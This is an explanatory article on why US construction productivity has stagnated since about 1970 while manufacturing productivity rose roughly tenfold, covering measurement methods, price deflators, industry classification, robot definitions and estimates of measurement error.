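# The productivity gap between manufacturing and construction, and what it implies for robotic automation

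## What does productivity mean in a factory and on a building site?

Manufacturing and construction both turn materials into physical objects by cutting, joining and assembling them. Over the past century American manufacturers learned to do this with far less labour per object, but builders, by most measures, did not. The size of the measured gap depends on what economists count as output, how they correct for inflation, and whom they count as a builder.

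### One house and one car

Labour productivity is output divided by the workers or hours that produced it. Hours are the better divisor, because a head count treats a part-timer and someone working sixty hours a week as equal. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official figures, and its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* explains what they include. The BLS counts the hours of employees, the self-employed and relatives who work unpaid in a family business. These hours include paid travel between job sites, which matters to a plumber but hardly at all to someone on a car assembly line. They also include coffee breaks and time lost to a stopped machine, but not paid leave.

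Output is harder to define. Suppose a house sells for $300,000 and takes $100,000 of materials and 1,000 hours of labour to build. Suppose also that a car sells for $40,000 and takes $30,000 of bought-in steel, seats, tyres, electronics and power, and 50 hours of the carmaker's labour.

| | House | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price (gross output) | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Bought-in materials, parts, energy and services (intermediate inputs) | $100,000 | $30,000 |
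| Value added | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Hours | 1,000 | 50 |
| Gross output per hour | $300 | $800 |
| Value added per hour | $200 | $200 |

The row labels follow the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts. Gross output is, for most industries, sales revenue. Value added is what remains after the producer has paid other firms for the things it used up, and it covers wages, profit and taxes on production. The $200 an hour therefore has to cover the builder's equipment, overheads and margin as well as wages. The car plant looks more than two and a half times as productive as the building site by gross output, but the two are equal by value added. The whole difference arises because the carmaker buys three quarters of the car from other firms.

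A second drawback of gross output is double counting. If the builder pays a roofing firm $20,000, the price of the roof appears once in the roofer's revenue and again in the builder's. Value added avoids this, and the value added of all industries sums to GDP. BLS also uses a compromise called sectoral output, which excludes only what firms in a sector sell to one another. For manufacturing as a whole, it counts the finished car but not the seats that an American seat-maker sells to an American carmaker. BLS uses value added for very large sectors such as nonfarm business, and sectoral output for manufacturing and for detailed industries.

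None of these measures can establish how many cars are equivalent to one house. If buyers bid up the price of the house by half, value added per hour rises from $200 to $350, although nobody on the site works any faster. Comparisons of the two industries therefore mostly measure how much the number of cars or houses built per hour of labour has grown.

### When machines replace hours

A builder can raise output per hour by hiring expensive machines, and labour productivity alone will not show whether the exchange was worth making. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures output relative to labour and capital together. The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow in 1957. Take the growth of output, subtract the growth of capital weighted by capital's share of income, subtract the growth of labour weighted by labour's share, and whatever is left is TFP growth. BLS rearranges the same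 terms to link the two measures:

*growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of TFP + capital's share × growth of capital per hour + labour's share × growth of labour composition*

Labour composition is a correction for the skill and experience of the workforce.

Suppose that capital earns a quarter of the value added in building a house and labour earns three quarters. The builder leases machines that let the crew build the same house in 10 per cent fewer hours, and the leases raise the capital in use by 30 per cent. Labour productivity rises by about 10 per cent. But TFP growth is zero, because the increase in capital (a quarter of 30, or 7.5 per cent) offsets the reduction in labour (three quarters of 10, also 7.5 per cent), leaving the weighted inputs unchanged. The builder has replaced wages with lease payments. A bricklaying robot that cost as much as the bricklayers it replaced would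 likewise raise labour productivity without raising TFP.

TFP is a residual, so it includes technology, economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources to better uses, as well as any error in measuring the other terms. The calculation assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so that income shares can stand in for the contributions of labour and capital. For detailed industries, BLS also subtracts the contributions of energy, materials and services. Under that method, a builder who wastes less timber raises TFP even if the house takes as many hours to build as before.

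### From dollars to buildings

Statisticians usually estimate how much was built by dividing spending by a price index, called a deflator when used this way, because they rarely have data on both the houses built and the hours worked to build them. Their choice of index can therefore determine what they conclude about productivity.

Suppose the builder of the $300,000 house later puts up an identical one with $75,000 of materials and 750 hours of labour, and sells it for $225,000. Productivity has risen, since 1,000 hours used to produce one building and would now produce one and a third. Assume that wages and material prices have not changed, and that the builder needs less labour and material. An input deflator tracks wages and material prices, so it stays at 100. An output deflator tracks the price of the finished building, so it falls to 75.

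| | First building | Second building, input deflator | Second building, output deflator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $300,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Price index | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Real output | $300,000 | $225,000 | $300,000 |
| Hours | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |
| Real output per hour | $300 | $300 | $400 |

With the input deflator, measured productivity doesn't change, because the statistician counts the second building as three quarters of a building, produced in three quarters of the time. With the output deflator, the statistician correctly counts it as a whole building, and productivity rises by a third.

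Dividing spending by the price of inputs gives, in effect, a quantity of inputs. Dividing that by hours compares inputs with inputs, so the ratio has little reason to move even if the builder becomes more efficient. But if the builder had kept the price at $300,000 and kept the saving as profit, even the input deflator would have shown $400 an hour. An input deflator therefore misses the gains that builders pass on to their customers, which under competition should be most of them.

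Most construction price indexes track the prices of inputs, according to *Labor Productivity in Construction* (2025) by Brian Potter of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The best known, from the trade magazine *Engineering News-Record*, follows the price of a fixed basket: 200 hours of labour, 1.128 tons of portland cement, 1,088 board feet of two-by-fours and a set weight of structural steel. If someone found a way to frame a house with half the timber, the basket would stay the same and the index would miss the saving. Output indexes, which track the prices of the buildings themselves, are scarcer, though the Census Bureau keeps one for single-family houses.

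An output index has its own difficulty because houses do not stay identical over time. New houses have gained bathrooms, insulation and stronger connections against wind and earthquakes. Part of any price rise therefore reflects these improvements, and whoever compiles the index has to separate that part from inflation. Whether the American indexes get this wrong by enough to matter is a separate question.

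Researchers can avoid deflators by measuring physical output instead of dollars. Houses per worker needs no price index, but it treats a house of 2,500 square feet as equal to one of 1,500. Square feet per worker is better. Task-level productivity is finer still, measuring the amount of one kind of work done per hour, such as square feet of wall framed. Researchers take it from the estimating guides that contractors use to price jobs. Even this measure can mislead when the work required for a wall changes. Potter points out that a framer who must now install more hurricane ties will frame fewer square feet per hour even when working just as fast.

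Productivity figures for the whole industry can also mislead, because they combine houses with skyscrapers and interstate highways. Suppose road crews produce $400 of real output per hour, house crews produce $200, and each group works half the hours. The average is $300. If road crews' share of the hours falls to a quarter and house crews' share rises to three quarters, the average falls to $250, even though every crew produces as much per hour as before. The drop comes entirely from a change in the output mix, which is the proportions of different kinds of construction in the total.

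### Where construction stops and manufacturing starts

American statistical agencies classify workplaces by their main activity under the North American Industry Classification System. In the Census Bureau's *Sector 23--Construction*, the construction sector covers roads, dams, sewers and power lines as well as housing, and includes site clearing, alterations, maintenance and repairs. It comprises general contractors, the masons, painters and electricians they hire, and firms that build houses for sale on their own land. Receipts for these housebuilders therefore include the price of the land.

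The simplest physical measure, new houses built per residential construction worker, counts the labour of workers who repair and remodel existing houses but not what they produce.

Some building work isn't counted in the construction sector. When a company in another industry uses its own employees to put up a shed, the work normally counts toward that company's industry. Similarly, a telephone company's own line crew counts as part of telecommunications, even though an independent contractor stringing the same cable would count as construction.

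Manufacturing includes much of what goes into a house. BLS's *Wood Product Manufacturing* lists wood trusses, manufactured homes (mobile homes) and prefabricated wood buildings, and the Census Bureau's *Sector 31-33--Manufacturing* adds ready-mixed concrete. Often the two sectors differ only in where the work happens. Under the 2002 definitions in *321 Wood Product Manufacturing*, a shop that makes wooden windows is a manufacturer, while a carpenter who makes the same window at the construction site is a finish carpentry contractor. For whole buildings, location doesn't always decide the classification. Under the 2022 text, reproduced in World Of Taxonomy's *Manufacturing*, a firm that makes prefabricated buildings remains a manufacturer even if it also erects them at the customer's site, but a general contractor who assembles modular houses on site is in construction.

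Prefabrication means making parts of a building, or whole sections of it, in a factory and assembling them on site. It therefore moves hours from construction's accounts to manufacturing's. Suppose the crew building the $300,000 house used to frame the roof on site from $8,000 of lumber in 60 hours, and the builder now buys finished trusses for $20,000 from a plant where the work also takes 60 hours. Total labour is unchanged, but the site now needs only 940 hours, so construction's gross output per hour rises from $300 to $319. Value added per hour stays at $200, because the builder's value added falls by the extra $12,000 spent on trusses as the hours fall. If the plant can do the job in 20 hours instead of 60, at the same price, the whole saving appears in manufacturing under a value-added measure, even though the plant is making part of a house.

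### Robots, and the places they work

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves itself, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy means carrying out a task based on the machine's current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, in which "robot" covers anything from a floor cleaner to a remote-controlled digger. An industrial robot, such as one that welds car bodies, must also be reprogrammable, multipurpose and programmable in at least three axes.

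A nail gun fails this test because it is powered but has no program, and an ordinary excavator fails because the driver does the sensing and deciding. Operating the excavator remotely doesn't change this, since ISO classes a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, a category that also includes unpowered exoskeletons. The words "a degree of" leave a grey area. An excavator whose computer holds the bucket to a programmed depth while a human steers has some autonomy and could reasonably be classed either way. A single-task robot, a machine built for one construction job such as drilling ceilings or tying reinforcing bars, qualifies if it finds its own way to the next hole or the next crossing of bars. If a worker has to line it up each time, it is closer to a power tool.

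How much autonomy a machine needs depends on where it works. A structured environment is a workplace that people have arranged so that parts, tools and other people are in predictable places. On a car line, the conveyor delivers each body to the same spot, a fixture clamps it, and a fence keeps passers-by out. As long as the body is in the right place, the robot can weld it correctly by moving through a list of positions and orientations that a programmer set in advance. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, calls these command poses.

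A building site is largely unstructured. Plots differ in size, shape, slope and the location of water and power connections. The house also changes as it goes up. A new wall may block a route that was open days earlier, and walls seldom stand exactly where the drawings show them. Fixed poses are therefore of little use. A machine has to measure its surroundings and correct its movements as it works, which ISO calls sensory control, and it usually has to travel to the work as well. The difference between structured and unstructured places is one of degree. A truss plant is a structured place that makes parts of houses, and a swept, empty office floor ready for ceiling anchors is far easier for a machine than a half-dug foundation in the rain.

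## How far have manufacturing and construction diverged since 1900?

Since the late 1930s, American manufacturers have raised output per worker about tenfold, while builders start roughly as many homes per worker as they did then. From the mid-1930s to about 1970, construction productivity often grew faster than manufacturing productivity. It then fell for half a century, and most of today's gap opened during that decline. Manufacturing productivity has stalled more recently, and output per hour in American factories is lower now than it was in 2011.

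### Homes per builder since 1900

D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, traced the number of homes started per construction worker back to 1900. The number was flat until the mid-1930s, climbed steeply until the early 1970s, and then fell sharply. They call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed the same shape for income inequality.

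The counts of homes and construction workers come from several records because no single agency has counted both for the whole period. The home counts come from a historical database of private nonfarm housing starts up to 1959 and the Census Bureau's survey of new residential construction from then on. An apartment and a detached house each count as one home. The worker counts come from the government's *Historical Statistics of the United States* up to 1945 and the BLS payroll survey from 1939. Where two records overlap, the figures are averages of the two.

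The worker count is the weaker half of the ratio. Total construction employment includes people who build roads and bridges, so a highway boom would make housebuilders look less productive. D'Amico and colleagues therefore prefer to divide by the number of people employed by general contractors who put up buildings. This excludes road crews, as well as plumbers, electricians and other specialists, who they say work mostly on existing houses. It still includes people who build offices and shops.

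Employment figures for general contractors exist only for scattered years before 1990: 1935, 1939, 1945 to 1952, 1960 to 1967, and every fifth year from 1967 to 1987. To fill the gaps, the study fitted a straight line to general contractors' share of construction employment and multiplied the estimated share by total construction employment, which is known for every year. It also tested a narrower count of residential general contractors only, which starts in 1967, and a wider one that adds all specialist contractors. Productivity rises and then falls in every version. The chosen version shows a slightly larger productivity gain than the others, so if it is wrong, it probably overstates construction's productivity growth.

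On that measure, a general contractor's employee accounted for about 0.96 new homes in 1939 and 0.98 in 2022. The count leaves out the hours of electricians, plumbers and roofers, so it doesn't show that one person can build a house in a year. The series also swings widely with the housing market, which makes any single year an unreliable endpoint, so the rise and fall between 1939 and 2022 is better evidence than the similarity of the two figures.

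### Cars and other factory goods

D'Amico and colleagues measured the motor industry's productivity in the same way. It produced 4.82 cars per employee in 1939 and about 25 in 2020. The employees include those of parts makers as well as carmakers, so a company could not raise the figure simply by buying gearboxes from an American supplier instead of making them. The researchers counted cars up to 1975, then extended the series with the Federal Reserve's index of car and light-truck production, because light trucks were a negligible part of the market before 1975 but have since taken most of it.

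Manufacturing as a whole has no natural unit to count, but its productivity can be measured by dividing the Federal Reserve's index of manufacturing output by manufacturing employment. This ratio grew tenfold between 1939 and 2022, or about 2.8 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for cars and 0.02 per cent for homes.

These averages combine periods with different trends. From 1935 to 1970, homes per construction worker often grew faster than either cars per car worker or factory output per factory worker. Construction therefore did not always lag, which matters for any theory of why it later did. D'Amico and colleagues date the divergence to around 1970, when local land-use regulation was also spreading. Their factory index begins in 1919 and their car count in 1929, so their only series from before the First World War is homes per construction worker, which was flat.

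### Value added since 1950

A count of homes leaves out everything else that builders make. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) measured productivity across the whole sector, including offices, roads and power lines. They divided inflation-adjusted value added from the national accounts by the number of full-time-equivalent employees, which counts two half-time workers as one. They circulated the study as a draft in February 2022, and the final version is a chapter in *Technology, Productivity, and Economic Growth* (2025).

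Through the 1950s and well into the 1960s, construction's labour productivity grew faster than that of the economy as a whole. By 1970 it had begun to fall. Value added per worker then declined by an average of about 1 per cent a year, leaving it about 40 per cent below its 1970 level by 2020, and below its 1950 level too. Manufacturing's labour productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

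Goolsbee and Syverson also calculated construction's TFP, which followed much the same path and also ended below its 1950 level. The pattern was similar when they used gross output instead of value added. The choice among the usual productivity measures therefore makes little difference, but they all depend on the same construction price index, which deserves more suspicion.

The agreement with the homes series is more telling, because that series counts dwellings and needs no price index, while the other study adds up the dollar value of a far wider range of structures. Both show construction productivity rising after the war and starting to fall sometime between the late 1960s and the early 1970s. They are not fully independent, since both rely on official employment counts, but an error in the price index could not have caused the downturn in homes per worker.

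Estimates of the fall vary. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, puts real output per construction worker in 2020 at more than 30 per cent below its 1970 level, rather than 40. It also finds that output per worker was about the same in 2023 as in 1948, while labour productivity across the whole economy more than tripled. Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024*, an article in the timber trade press, reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found a similar decline. The difference between a 30 and a 40 per cent fall matters to builders, but it is small compared with the ninefold rise in manufacturing.

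The consultancy McKinsey measured value added per hour rather than per worker. A 2025 paper from the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, reports McKinsey's finding that between 1947 and 2010 this measure rose by a factor of 1.1 in construction, 8.6 in manufacturing and 16.1 in agriculture. Agriculture improved more than manufacturing even though farmers, like builders, work outdoors on plots that are never quite alike. The paper also cites 2013 work by Paul Teicholz, which found that construction's labour productivity declined slightly between 1964 and 2012 while the rest of the economy's rose two and a half times.

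| Source | Measure | Period | Construction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D’Amico and colleagues | Homes per general-contractor employee; factory output per employee | 1939–2022 | 0.96 to 0.98 homes | Manufacturing × 10 |
| D’Amico and colleagues | Cars per motor-industry employee | 1939–2020 | – | 4.82 to about 25 cars |
| McKinsey, in the Aspen Institute paper | Value added per hour | 1947–2010 | × 1.1 | Manufacturing × 8.6; agriculture × 16.1 |
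| Richmond Fed | Real output per worker | 1948–2023 | Unchanged | Whole economy more than × 3 |
| Goolsbee and Syverson | Real value added per full-time-equivalent employee | 1950–2020 | Below its 1950 level | Manufacturing more than × 9 |
| Teicholz, in the Aspen Institute paper | Labour productivity | 1964–2012 | Slight decline | Rest of economy × 2.5 |
| Goolsbee and Syverson | Real value added per full-time-equivalent employee | 1970–2020 | Down about 40% | – |
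| Goldman Sachs, in Lesprom | Labour productivity | 1970–2024 | Down 30% | – |

Dividing manufacturing's productivity growth by construction's gives a rough measure of the divergence. The ratio is nearly ten on the physical measures since 1939, more than nine on value added per worker since 1950, and about eight on McKinsey's value added per hour from 1947 to 2010. Because these ratios compare growth, they don't mean that a factory worker produces eight or ten times as much as a builder.

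### What buyers paid

Productivity gains that producers pass on to their customers should lower prices. D'Amico and colleagues compared the inflation-adjusted prices of new homes and new cars, which moved together from 1950 to 1970 and then diverged. Since 1960, the real price of new homes has doubled, while that of new cars has fallen by 60 per cent.

The price of a home also reflects the value of the land and the difficulty of getting permission to build on it, so its doubling overstates the rise in construction costs. A cleaner comparison uses figures from R.S. Means, which publishes cost guides for contractors and regularly prices the same plain, one-storey house of 1,800 square feet. Those prices cover only physical construction.

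Before 1997, this modest house had a cheaper roof, no downspouts and one less coat of paint, so the earlier costs were adjusted to include those improvements. With the specification held constant, the real cost of building it rose by 18 per cent between 1985 and 2021. The increase was $17.52 per square foot, or about $31,500 for the whole house, in 2021 dollars. Higher wages or timber prices could explain some of the increase, so it isn't a measure of productivity. But costs would be very unlikely to rise this much if builders were becoming much more productive.

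### Other countries

Construction productivity has also been weak outside the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson looked at the 29 countries for which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes growth in construction value added per employee. Between 1996 and 2019, construction productivity fell on average in 16 of them and in the European Union as a whole. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4 per cent a year, while labour productivity in their economies overall grew by 1.6 per cent.

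Over 23 years those rates compound to a gain of about 10 per cent for builders and 44 per cent for workers in general. This gap is smaller than the American one, partly because it compares construction with whole economies, including restaurants and schools, rather than with factories. The data also start in 1996, long after the American boom ended, so they can't show whether other countries had a similar boom before their own slowdowns. But construction productivity fell in other countries too, so the problem isn't purely American. An explanation specific to the United States covers only part of it unless it also accounts for those countries.

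Growth rates don't show how well American builders perform today compared with foreign ones. Office construction costs provide some evidence. D'Amico and colleagues used costs that the consultancy Turner & Townsend reported in 2022 for offices of up to twenty floors in the centres of 31 cities. A square metre cost $6,994 in New York, $6,540 in San Francisco and $4,642 in Chicago, compared with $3,107 in Paris, $2,437 in Singapore and $751 in São Paulo. The average across all 31 cities was $3,004.

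Much of this spread reflects wages. To remove this effect, the authors priced three standard baskets in each city: a set number of hours from various trades, a set quantity of concrete, steel, glass, timber and plasterboard, and the hire of a mobile crane with its operator. They then estimated how much of the cost of an office these input prices could account for. In Chicago, they left only $67 per square metre unexplained. Offices in Houston cost $834 per square metre less than the input prices predicted, while those in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles cost between $650 and $815 more.

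High construction costs in American cities do not by themselves prove that American crews work inefficiently. Expensive labour and materials are enough to explain the costs in Chicago and Houston, but not all of the costs in the coastal cities. The remainder might come from crews needing more hours per square metre, but it might equally come from higher profit margins or more lavish offices.

### The stall in American factories

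Manufacturing productivity's tenfold rise stopped, or nearly stopped, well over a decade ago. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has compared growth in factory output per hour across business cycles since 1987, and its release *Productivity and Costs* (2026) extends the data for the current cycle to mid-2026.

| Business cycle | Growth in manufacturing output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | 2.2 |
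| 1990–2001 | 3.7 |
| 2001–2007 | 4.7 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.1 |
| 2019 to mid-2026 | 0.5 |

Manufacturing output per hour more than doubled between early 1987 and late 2007, based on compounding the growth rates in the first three rows. It rose only about 1 per cent in total over the next twelve years, when even the 3.7 per cent annual growth of the 1990s would have raised it by more than half.

The quarterly index of manufacturing productivity peaked in early 2011. In the third quarter of 2025 it was still nearly 4 per cent below that peak, at about its level in the winter of 2009–10, even after growing at an annual rate of around 3 per cent or more in each of the first three quarters of 2025. Growth then slowed, and in the second quarter of 2026 output per hour was only 1.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. It rose 2.5 per cent among makers of durable goods such as machinery and vehicles,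 but fell 0.2 per cent among makers of nondurables such as food and chemicals.

The stall in manufacturing productivity is widespread. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), productivity fell between 2019 and 2025 in 54 of the 80 manufacturing industries the agency tracks. Makers of computers and related equipment raised output per hour by an average of 13 per cent a year from 1987 to 2025, the best record of any industry, but even their output per hour fell by 0.4 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019.

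Most of the productivity gap between manufacturing and construction opened in the four decades after 1970, when manufacturing productivity rose sharply and construction productivity fell. McKinsey's comparison stops in 2010, just before manufacturing productivity peaked. A series that runs to 2020 or 2022 adds a decade in which manufacturing contributed almost nothing to the gap, so any widening since 2010 is due to the continued decline in construction productivity.

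### Construction's recent record

Whether construction kept getting worse depends on the part of the industry. For the sector as a whole, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that labour productivity rose by 1.9 per cent in 2024 and TFP by 1.2 per cent. The same release shows manufacturing labour productivity falling by 0.9 per cent that year, although the agency's later quarterly figures show it roughly flat. But from 2019 to 2024, construction's TFP fell by 0.7 per cent a year, compared with a fall of 0.1 per cent a year in manufacturing. Construction output grew by 1.5 per cent a year, while the labour, capital and purchases used to produce it grew by 2.2 per cent. Of these inputs, services bought from other firms grew fastest, at more than 10 per cent a year.

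BLS advises caution with these sector-wide figures because output is hard to measure outside manufacturing. It has more confidence in its estimates for four narrower industries, for which it has suitable price indexes. An earlier BLS study of these four found much stronger productivity growth than any of the long-run series. IIBEC, a trade association of building-enclosure consultants, reports in *BLS Study Touts Construction Productivity* that output per hour grew by 1.1 per cent a year in single-family housebuilding and 3.7 per cent in apartment building between 1987 and 2016. Manufacturing averaged a little under 3 per cent over about the same years, based on the cycle rates above.

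The figures come with a large qualification. They leave out the hours of subcontractors, who do much of the work. ENR's *Productivity Gains Found in New Data* gives the study's results with those hours included:

| Industry | Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year | With subcontractors' hours | Subcontractors' share of hours, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family housing | 1987–2016 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 44.2% |
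| Apartment buildings | 1987–2016 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 74.5% |
| Industrial buildings | 2006–2016 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 84.9% |
| Highways, streets and bridges | 2002–2016 | About 0 | –2.2 | 43.2% |

Apartment builders' productivity growth halves, and road builders go from no growth to a marked decline. The other two barely change. Housebuilding still improves by both measures, which conflicts with the fall in homes per worker that D'Amico and colleagues found. The two results can't both be a full account of how builders fared, so how each study measures a house needs closer scrutiny.

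Later figures for the same industries are less encouraging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) shows productivity in both single-family and apartment building trending down from 2007 to 2019, then rising unevenly from 2019 to 2024. In 2024, it rose by 6.1 per cent in single-family building but fell by 12.8 per cent in apartment building, where output shrank by an eighth while hours rose slightly. Productivity in highway building has declined every year since 2021.

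Industrial building, which mostly means factories, is the outlier. Its productivity rose by 45.7 per cent in 2023 and by another 16 per cent in 2024, a gain of nearly 70 per cent in two years. Crews are unlikely to have become that much faster. Output rose by half in 2023 while officially counted hours rose by only 2.6 per cent, and subcontractors did about 85 per cent of the industry's work in the latest figures BLS had for the study. A main contractor who wins a huge order and hands most of it to other firms adds the full value of the building to output but very few hours to the count. The four industries together employ only about an eighth of American construction workers, so even a large, real gain in one of them would have little effect on the productivity of the whole sector.

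## How much of the gap comes from measurement error?

Measurement error could account for most of the recorded fall in American construction productivity since 1970, but probably for less than half of the gap between construction and manufacturing. Official figures omit some of the improvement in new buildings, and so understate construction productivity. They also count the rapid improvement of computers as growth in manufacturing productivity. After generous allowances for both, manufacturing productivity still grew much faster than construction productivity between 1987 and 2019.

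### Why the price index matters so much

From 1950 to 1969, construction prices and prices in general both rose by about 2.4 per cent a year. After 1970, according to Goolsbee and Syverson, the construction deflator rose by 5.47 per cent a year, while the GDP deflator, which covers everything the economy produces, rose by 3.37 per cent. Over fifty years, that difference makes construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to everything else.

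The fall in construction productivity depends on the rise in construction prices. Construction's share of GDP in current dollars has no long-run trend, so its output falls behind the rest of the economy only when statisticians adjust for prices. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the GDP deflator instead of the construction deflator, construction productivity grew throughout 1950–2020 and nearly kept up with the whole economy.

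This doesn't show that the construction deflator is wrong. Suppose builders need as many hours per house as they did in 1970, while workers elsewhere double both their output and their pay. Builders have to match that pay to keep their workers, so houses become more expensive relative to other goods. Dividing by the GDP deflator would then show a large rise in builders' productivity even though each house took as long as before, because the result would measure what a builder's earnings can buy.

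A better test is to find what drove the price rise. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the prices of construction's materials and bought-in services rose about as fast as the GDP deflator. Pay per worker rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than in the rest of the economy, less than a tenth of the difference between the construction and GDP deflators. Revenue exceeded costs by an average of 1.6 per cent, and that margin widened far too little to explain the price rise. So either builders needed more labour and materials for the same building, or buildings improved in ways that the index recorded as inflation.

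Goolsbee and Syverson doubt that unmeasured quality improvements explain the gap, because better buildings should need more expensive materials or more skilled workers, and they find no sign of either in input prices. But a builder can also improve a house by using more of the same inputs. For example, doubling the thickness of the insulation makes a house better without changing the price per unit of insulation.

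They also report that construction's output per unit of materials and services rose until the late 1960s and then fell for half a century. This measure relies on the same disputed price index, so it isn't separate evidence of decline. Materials and services accounted for 60.5 per cent of construction revenue in the early 1950s and 48.9 per cent in the late 2010s. If output prices had risen only as fast as the prices of materials and services, output per unit of materials and services would have risen by about 24 per cent instead of falling.

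The labour figures are a less likely source of error. A constant error wouldn't change growth rates, so an error would have to grow to cause a downturn. Goolsbee and Syverson compared three official counts of construction workers and found no break in the late 1960s, when productivity turned down. The counts probably miss many undocumented workers, which would make productivity look higher than it is.

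### Counting homes and square feet

Counting homes avoids the need for a price index. Goolsbee and Syverson divided completed homes by the number of people employed by housebuilding firms. Single-family builders completed an average of 2.63 homes per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s, a fall of about 11 per cent. For apartment builders, the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0, or about 6 per cent. The levels are high because the employee count leaves out specialist subcontractors.

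But the average new single-family house grew by 49 per cent, from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. When Goolsbee and Syverson counted square feet instead of homes, productivity in single-family building rose slightly instead of falling. From 1990 to 2020, output per employee averaged 7,120 square feet a year, and its trend rose by 37.4 square feet, or 0.5 per cent, a year. The total gain along that trend is about 17 per cent, far less than the growth in the size of the house. Comparing two individual years can suggest a much larger gain, because output per employee collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and then recovered. The data are compatible with trend growth of anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. In apartment building, square feet per employee had no clear trend.

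*Productivity Growth in Construction*, by the BLS economists Sveikauskas, Rowe and colleagues, used a price index that counts a larger house, or one with more bathrooms, as more output. This helps reconcile the productivity growth that BLS found in housebuilding with the decline in homes per worker.

| Measure of single-family building | Period | Change, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Homes per employee of housebuilding firms (Goolsbee and Syverson) | 1990–2020 | About –1 |
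| Square feet per employee of housebuilding firms (Goolsbee and Syverson) | 1990–2020 | 0.5 |
| Price-adjusted output per hour, excluding subcontractors (Sveikauskas and colleagues) | 1987–2014 | 1.2 |
| Price-adjusted output per hour, including subcontractors (Sveikauskas and colleagues) | 1987–2014 | 1.1 |

The BLS team also removed the effect of the housing cycle, because builders produce more per hour when they start more homes. The estimate of 1.1 per cent therefore describes how productivity would have grown if housing starts had been steady. Without this adjustment, productivity in the team's later figures grew by only 0.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2016, or 0.7 per cent with subcontractors' hours included.

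### How much better are new houses?

Square feet don't capture better windows or sturdier foundations. The Census Bureau's price index for single-family houses uses a regression to estimate how much buyers pay for features such as floor area, bathrooms, garages and air conditioning, and removes the effect of changes in those features from the price. But it doesn't record countertops, flooring, window efficiency or the durability of materials, so if these improve, the index counts the resulting price increase as inflation.

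In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (2025), the Federal Reserve Board economists Garcia and Molloy tried to estimate how large this error could be. They first used cost guides from R.S. Means, which let them hold many more features fixed than the Census Bureau does. They priced eight designs, from a small one-storey house with wood siding to a large brick one with marble countertops. Between 1987 and 2019, the cost of building them rose by an average of 3.2 per cent a year, the same rate as the Census index. The match suggests almost no error, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the guide adds up the costs of materials and installation. If its publisher is slow to notice that crews have become faster, the guide will overstate the rise in costs too.

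Garcia and Molloy also looked for direct evidence of quality. Houses that tax assessors rate as high quality sell for about 18 per cent more than others with the same recorded features. Assessors probably judge houses against others of the same period, so a general improvement wouldn't show up in their ratings. Garcia and Molloy therefore assumed the most extreme change possible, in which the share of new houses that were of high quality rose from zero in 1987 to 100 per cent in 2019. Even that would have added only about 0.5 percentage points a year to the price index. They had better data for energy efficiency. New houses of the 2000s and 2010s used almost 25 per cent less energy than those of the 1970s and 1980s, after adjusting for size and region. The lifetime savings were worth about 7 per cent of the value of the structure, or 0.23 per cent a year.

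Their largest estimate comes from a statistical method by the economist Emily Oster, which uses the effect of recorded features to bound the effect of unrecorded ones. In survey data, recent houses were worth 1.191 more than older ones on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting for size, bathrooms and other recorded features reduced the difference to 0.989, and raised the share of the variation in house values that the model explained from 48 to 66 per cent. Garcia and Molloy then assumed that unrecorded features matter as much as recorded ones, and that a complete model would explain 1.3 times as much of the variation, or 85.8 per cent:

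*corrected price rise = 0.989 – (1.191 – 0.989) × (0.858 – 0.66) ÷ (0.66 – 0.48) ≈ 0.767*

This adjustment lowers annual price growth from 3.35 to 2.59 per cent, which implies an error of about 0.8 percentage points. It rests on the generous assumption that unrecorded features improved as dramatically as the number of bathrooms. The share of new single-family houses with at least three bathrooms rose from 11 to 35 per cent between the 1980s and the 2010s. The same method gave an error of only 0.2 points in a second data set covering sales from 2000 to 2019.

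Garcia and Molloy used the 0.8 figure to calculate the largest plausible error for the whole construction sector:

| Contribution to construction productivity growth, 1987–2019 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Published growth | –0.45 |
| Unrecorded quality in houses and apartments, and in other work deflated with house prices | +0.39 |
| Unrecorded quality in other structures | +0.11 |
| Use of input prices as deflators | +0.08 |
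| Corrected growth | 0.13 |

The correction raises the 2019 productivity level by 21 per cent, but growth remains close to zero. Construction was the only major industry whose published productivity fell over the period, and it remains far behind all the others even after the correction.

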